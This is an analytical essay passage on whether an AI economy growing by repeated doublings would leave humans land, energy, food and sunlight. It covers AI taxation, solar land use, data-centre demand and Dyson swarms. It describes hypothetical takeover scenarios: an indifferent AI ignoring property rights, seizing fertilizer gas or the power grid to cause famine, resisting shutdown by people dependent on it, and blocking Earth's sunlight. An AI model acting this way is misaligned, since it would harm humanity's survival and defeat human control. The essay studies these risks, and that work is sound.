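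Taxes could also pass some of the machines' output to people. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest relying on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers, along with taxes on land rents, which don't reduce production because the supply of land is fixed. Once AIs use much of the output for their own purposes, governments would have to tax the AIs' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent a year. For an industry that doubles every year, this tax would lengthen each doubling by only about three weeks.

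In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of computers and robots. They therefore favour giving everyone a share of that capital, or a basic income funded by taxing it. But their conclusion is for a world where AI is aligned with people, and transfers are irrelevant if AI ignores property rights.

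Governments would have to want to collect such taxes. Smith thinks they would, since societies rarely let a few people own everything while the rest die. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

The protection is weaker still against an indifferent optimizer strong enough to take what it wants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. If people get a share $x$, and each unit has become $s$ times as productive in their hands, their well-being is $1 - e^{-sx}$. Before AI they had everything, with $x = 1$ and $s = 1$. To be as well off as they were then, they need a share of

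$$x_h = \frac{1}{s}$$

With a twentyfold gain in productivity, people would need only a twentieth of the resources. But an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them that share only if it expected to lose more than a twentieth of its output by refusing. It could lose that much if it still needed people's work, or if they could do enough damage to it. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. By the same reasoning, a title deed would protect a farmer only while the AI would lose something by ignoring it.

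The model is about whether people would be as well off as before, but they could lose most of what they have and still eat. An AI might also find it easier to buy land than to fight for it, at least for a while, so ownership could delay the loss of the fields even if it didn't prevent it.

### How soon panels would cover the fields

Solar farms need gaps so that one row of panels doesn't shade the next, and they produce about 20 watts per square metre of ground on average, around half of what the panels alone produce per square metre. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Panels there would supply

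$$1.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{m}^2 \times 20\ \text{W/m}^2 = 3.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{W}$$

which is 16 times the energy the world uses now, or four doublings.

| Doublings from today | Energy use (watts) | Solar farms needed (million km²) | Comparable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | 1 | Egypt |
| 2 | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | 4 | a quarter of all cropland |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 16 | all cropland |
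| 5.6 | $9.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 48 | all cropland and pasture |
| 7 | $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 128 | nearly all land without ice |

An industry that ran on sunlight could start with deserts instead of farmland, since deserts are sunnier and few people live in them. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, enough to supply nine times the world's present energy use. But if energy use doubled every year from today's level, solar farms would fill the Sahara in a little more than three years and could fill all the world's cropland about a year and a half later.

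If an AI used all ice-free land except farmland for solar power, it would have about 82 million square kilometres instead of 130 million. Its solar supply would stop growing two-thirds of a doubling sooner, which is eight months at one doubling a year. If it left only the eighth of today's farmland that could keep everyone alive on bread, growth would stop less than four weeks sooner. The remaining fields might still fail, because clearing the world's forests would change where rain falls.

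A large nuclear station produces roughly 1,000 watts for each square metre of its site, fifty times as much as a solar farm. Stations supplying sixteen times the world's present energy use would fit into an area about the size of Poland. But a reactor releases about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity. If an AI drew all its power from reactors, the heat would become deadly between the eighth and ninth doubling of energy use, before the stations needed as much land as crops do now. The factories and computers that used the electricity would also need land.

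Cooling could also take a lot of water. A reactor with cooling towers evaporates about 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At sixteen times today's energy use, this rate would consume 7,000 cubic kilometres a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 that people now take from rivers, lakes and wells. An AI could avoid this by building on the coast and using seawater.

People could drink seawater too if they had the electricity to remove the salt, which takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all the fresh water people use, including for irrigation, would take about 8 percent of the world's present energy use, plus the energy for pumping. A city that had lost both its river and its electricity could not do this.

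Power from orbit would free more land. Ground antennas receiving it could produce perhaps 100 watts per square metre, five times as much as a solar farm, and farmers might grow crops underneath if the antennas were open mesh. Machines that stayed in orbit and used the power there would need no fields. Growiec and colleagues expect that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet might compete for energy, land and minerals unless the AI economy was in space. But an AI's industry on the ground might fill the farmland in only four or five years, so the AI would have to be able to build on that scale in orbit before then.

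### Electricity, fertilizer and transport

People could lose their food without losing any land. About half of humanity depends on crops grown with nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make from air, mostly using natural gas. Making it takes 1 to 2 percent of the world's energy. The world's grain stores would feed people for only three or four months. If an AI controlled the gas supply and used the gas for something else, it could cause a famine before industry had doubled in size once.

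Such a famine would probably not kill everyone. Farmers without synthetic nitrogen could still feed perhaps half of today's population, and many villages in Africa already use hardly any fertilizer. But cities also depend on diesel for lorries, fuel for ships, and electricity for water pumps and cold stores. Without these, they would run short of food and water within days or weeks.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower version, in which people could lose essential supplies without anyone cutting them off, because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people need when other customers pay better. People might also be unable to take over running the plants, because students and companies would have stopped investing in skills that machines were about to replace.

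Machines need a power grid too, so an AI would probably keep one running, but it wouldn't have to keep homes connected. Grid operators already choose whom to disconnect when supply runs short. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies in Texas, and more than four million homes and businesses lost power. At least 246 people died in the storm, mostly from the cold. Since 2025, a Texas law has let the grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency so that homes can keep their power. An AI that ran the grid for its own purposes would have no reason to give homes that priority.

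This dependence also makes it harder for people to resist. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the automated firms without fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who rely on them to live.

### What data centres take today

Data centres are the closest existing example of a machine industry competing with households for electricity. They used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and, at recent growth rates, would use roughly 2 percent in 2026. Their share is much higher in some countries, at about 4.4 percent in the United States in 2023 and 22 percent in Ireland in 2024.

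The effect on bills is clearest in the part of the eastern United States where a company called PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand is highest. The price was $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, and $329 for the year that began in June 2026. A home that draws three kilowatts at peak times would pay about $360 a year, up from about $32, if its supplier passed on the full price. The market's independent monitor attributes nearly half of the cost of three recent auctions to data centres, including some not yet built.

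Water is mostly a local problem. American data centres evaporated about 66 million tonnes of water on site for cooling in 2023. Even if that had doubled by 2026, it would be less than a thousandth of what American farmers take for irrigation. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

Data centres take very little land. Solar panels supplying all the world's data centres in 2026 would cover less than 4,000 square kilometres, an area equal to about one part in 4,000 of the world's cropland. Good sites are scarcer than land in general. An opinion piece in Fair Observer describes investors competing for grid connections, water rights in the American West and land with building permits, because spending more can't quickly create more of them.

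So far, data centres compete with people over prices and sites, and human owners do the bidding. Some households pay more for electricity and some towns worry about their wells, but data centres have not destroyed enough human habitat to threaten anyone's survival. Their electricity use would have to double twelve more times before supplying it required solar panels on all the world's cropland. That would take sixty years at the recent growth rate of about 15 percent a year, or twelve years if an automated industry could double its power supply every year.

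## Whether growth in space would spare the Earth or take its sunlight

If industry doubled every year, its solar farms could fill the world's cropland within four or five years, and its heat would be deadly after about ten. Space has far more room for industry than the Earth, so Tipler and Schmidhuber expect AIs to move there and leave people alone. Their move would protect people only if the AIs left early enough and whatever they built around the Sun still let light through to the Earth.

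### Earth first or space first

An AI would start out among existing factories, mines and power stations. Computing has the most ambitious plans of any industry today to move off the planet. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to run up to a million data-centre satellites. China has already launched twelve computing satellites, which have run an Alibaba language model.

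The main reason to put data centres in orbit is that a solar panel there collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. But launching a kilogram now costs about $1,500, and Forethought estimates that the price would have to fall to around $100 before data centres in orbit cost no more than those on Earth. Unless AI transforms the economy first, few data centres are likely to be in orbit before 2030, though most new ones might go there during the 2030s.

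Companies also want to build in space to avoid delays and opposition on Earth. In parts of the United States they wait up to five years for a grid connection, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion. Scientific American describes officials who have begun to refuse server farms because of the land, power and water they use. An AI powerful enough to ignore such officials could build on the nearest field, so it would not have this reason to leave Earth.

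Most of the industry behind orbital data centres would also stay on Earth. Factories here would make the rockets, the solar panels and the computing hardware, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cost in Forethought's middle estimate.

Launching rockets also takes a lot of energy. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift about 150 tonnes. By Forethought's figures, that payload is enough for a data centre of about 3.7 megawatts, whose panels would take five months to generate as much energy as the methane contained. Binder's lightweight solar farm on the ground would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, not counting the factories. Lighter satellites would narrow the gap, but even a rocket carrying only the best radiators Forethought considers would need ten days to make up for its fuel. An AI in a hurry would therefore probably build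 on the ground first.

Shortages of materials wouldn't force the AI to leave Earth early either. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates that his solar panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium once they supplied about five times the world's present energy use. But seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium. Copper would run short only after panels had covered most of the land.

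The AI could also send a small factory into space while it kept building on Earth. The factory would start far behind industry on Earth, and people would be safe only if growth on Earth stopped while the factory caught up.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for growth in space comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how hard it would be to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The probes would need a great deal of energy, so the plan begins by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

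Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to throw rock into space. Factories there make the rock into mirrors and engines, which beam power back to Mercury so that the machines can launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material;
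- it takes five years to turn the material into working collectors;
- half of the planet is suitable for making them.

On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. The finished swarm has enough mirrors to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

Growing from one square kilometre to the $4.2 \times 10^{16}$ in that sphere takes 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. At that pace, the swarm would take about seven years to supply as much energy as the world uses now. In that time, an industry on Earth that doubled every year would double seven times, and its solar farms would then need nearly all the ice-free land. Starting with a factory a hundred times larger would save the swarm almost four years.

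Mercury might also get too hot. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin if the swarm sent all the Sun's power there. No known solid survives much above 4,000 kelvin. Keeping the surface at 4,000 would stretch the work to about fifty years, and keeping it at 2,000, around the melting point of rock, to more than 800.

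But the AI may not need all of Mercury. The mirrors in the plan weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. If they weighed a hundredth of that, a hundredth of the planet would be enough, and the machines could lift it in about fourteen years at 2,000 kelvin. The asteroid belt contains nearly that much material, and its scattered rocks would shed heat more easily.

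Other estimates vary enormously. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also estimates that a swarm could be built from Mercury within decades. But *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* finds that a swarm based around Mars could supply 18 trillion watts within fifty years, which is less than the world uses now and trillions of times less than Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long such projects would take a given number of AIs. The date is therefore very uncertain, but if the swarm grows by doubling, people would notice little change in the sunlight until the last few years.

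### Darkness and infrared

A full swarm at Mercury's distance would block sunlight from reaching the Earth. People would die because plants could no longer grow, even if no machine landed on farmland.

Whether the Earth would also freeze depends on what the AI did with the energy. If it beamed the power away or aimed its waste heat elsewhere, the Earth would get very cold. Losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool the planet by about 7 degrees, even without counting the extra light that spreading ice would reflect. In climate models, a loss of about this size can freeze the oceans to the equator. A swarm that doubled every seven months would go from blocking a tenth of the light to all of it in about two years.

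If the AI used the power inside the swarm, nearly all of it would turn into heat there, and the collectors would radiate it as infrared. The outside of the swarm would settle at about 360°C, which is too cool to glow visibly. From the Earth it would look like a black disc more than eighty times as wide as the Sun looks now. The Earth would receive about as much energy as before, so it might stay warm, but plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis.

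### How large a gap the Earth needs

An AI that wanted to spare people could leave a gap in the swarm. If Anyone Builds It gives the Earth's share of the Sun's light as one part in 2.2 billion, which agrees with the figure in Yudkowsky's essay. (The website also gives the share as a percentage, which is a hundred times too high.) Yudkowsky is behind both figures, but they are easy to check. For a planet of radius $R$ at distance $d$ from the Sun, the share is

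$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{R}{d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

A gap of that size would have to move with the Earth around the Sun. A fixed gap that worked all year would have to be a band around the whole sphere, covering a share $R/d$ of it, or about $4 \times 10^{-5}$. That is 94,000 times the share that the moving gap would cover.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point. In fact the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the light that reaches us comes from the whole of its disc. For collectors at distance $r$, the gap needs a half-width of

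$$w = R_\odot\left(1 - \frac{r}{d}\right) + R\,\frac{r}{d}$$

where $R_\odot$ is the Sun's radius. The band then covers about $w/r$ of the sphere, and the moving gap about a quarter of the square of that.

| Position of the collectors | Moving gap, share of sphere | Fixed band, share of sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Any distance, with the Sun as a point | $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.004% |
| 10 solar radii | 0.2% | 9.5% |
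| Mercury's distance | 0.0014% | 0.74% |
| Venus's distance | 0.00008% | 0.18% |
| Beyond the Earth's orbit | none | none |

Most of the light that passed through these larger gaps would miss the Earth, so the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. Even without those extra collectors, if the swarm doubled every seven months, leaving a band open at Mercury's distance would delay its growth by only about two days.

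Keeping the band empty is harder. The plane of any ordinary orbit passes through the centre of the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the Earth's orbital plane twice each time around. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes unusual orbits that could be stacked in parallel, leaving room for a band. But sunlight would have to push on the collectors hard enough to hold them above or below the Earth's plane. Near the Sun's poles, even a perfect mirror would have to weigh no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, less than a two-thousandth of the weight of Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors.

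Collectors closer to the Sun would keep drifting across a moving gap because, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes, they travel faster than the Earth. The AI could turn each one edge-on whenever it passed between the Earth and the Sun. On average, a collector would have to be edge-on for a few hours every few decades. The AI would lose almost no power, but it would have to keep controlling every collector and clearing away broken ones for as long as people needed daylight.

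If the AI left a gap in the swarm to let the Earth's normal sunlight through, infrared from the swarm would still add to that sunlight. If a full swarm radiated its heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about twice as much energy as now. By the same formula as for waste heat, the Earth would warm by more than 50 degrees. A swarm that caught only a sixth of the Sun's light would warm it by about 11 degrees, as much as ten doublings of industry on the ground. To prevent this, the AI would also have to aim its heat away from the Earth, perhaps to the north and south of the plane in which the planets move.

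### Stopping at part of the Sun

The AI could avoid shading the Earth by building beyond the Earth's orbit. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concludes that a sphere of solar cells would have to be larger than the Earth's orbit for life on Earth to continue. But the warm panels of a complete sphere would raise the Earth's temperature by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

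Peters therefore suggests a partial swarm at a little more than twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance, turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. In an interview with pv magazine, he compares this to the warming people are already heading for.

Four percent of the Sun's output is almost 800 billion times the energy the world uses now. An industry could double nearly forty times from today's level before it needed more than that, and the rest of the Sun's output would allow fewer than five further doublings. So an AI could complete most of its doublings without making the Earth unlivable, if it grew in space. Materials would be a problem, because the silicon in the solar cells of Peters's design would have more than fifty times the mass of the entire asteroid belt. Thinner cells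 would need much less silicon.

An AI that wanted to send probes to distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe put them out of reach might not need a full swarm either. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if each probe delivers a 30-gram self-copying machine, a full swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with at most six hours of its power. Peters's partial swarm could do it in about two days. But if each machine weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would take a full swarm between about 750 and 11,400 years, and the partial swarm eight times as long. The AI would then have a strong reason to collect more of the Sun's light.

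After the launches, the AI could still use the Sun's energy for something else. It would leave most of the sunlight alone only if it had no use for more or wanted to keep the Earth livable. Yudkowsky thinks an AI is unlikely to be content with a little energy. If training gives it a hundred goals, probably at least one of them will always benefit from a bit more. Even an AI that wanted to avoid effort might find it easiest to build a helper that worked without limit.

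The argument about many goals is stronger, because a single open-ended goal is enough to make an AI keep seeking energy. But it depends on a guess about what training produces, and a goal that gained only slightly from extra energy might be outweighed by others that favoured stopping. The argument about helpers assumes that a lazy AI wouldn't bother to set limits on the helper. An AI that really was content could leave the Earth its sunlight even if it cared nothing for people, as long as no other AI took that sunlight.

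An indifferent optimizer that can always use more would still take the Earth's sunlight, even if it would lose very little by leaving that light alone. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* describes a swarm that a builder with a different goal could make from Mercury. The swarm would slowly remove gas from the Sun, keeping the Earth in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. A complete swarm at the planned distance of ten solar radii would block the Earth's light, so its builders would have to leave a gap on purpose.
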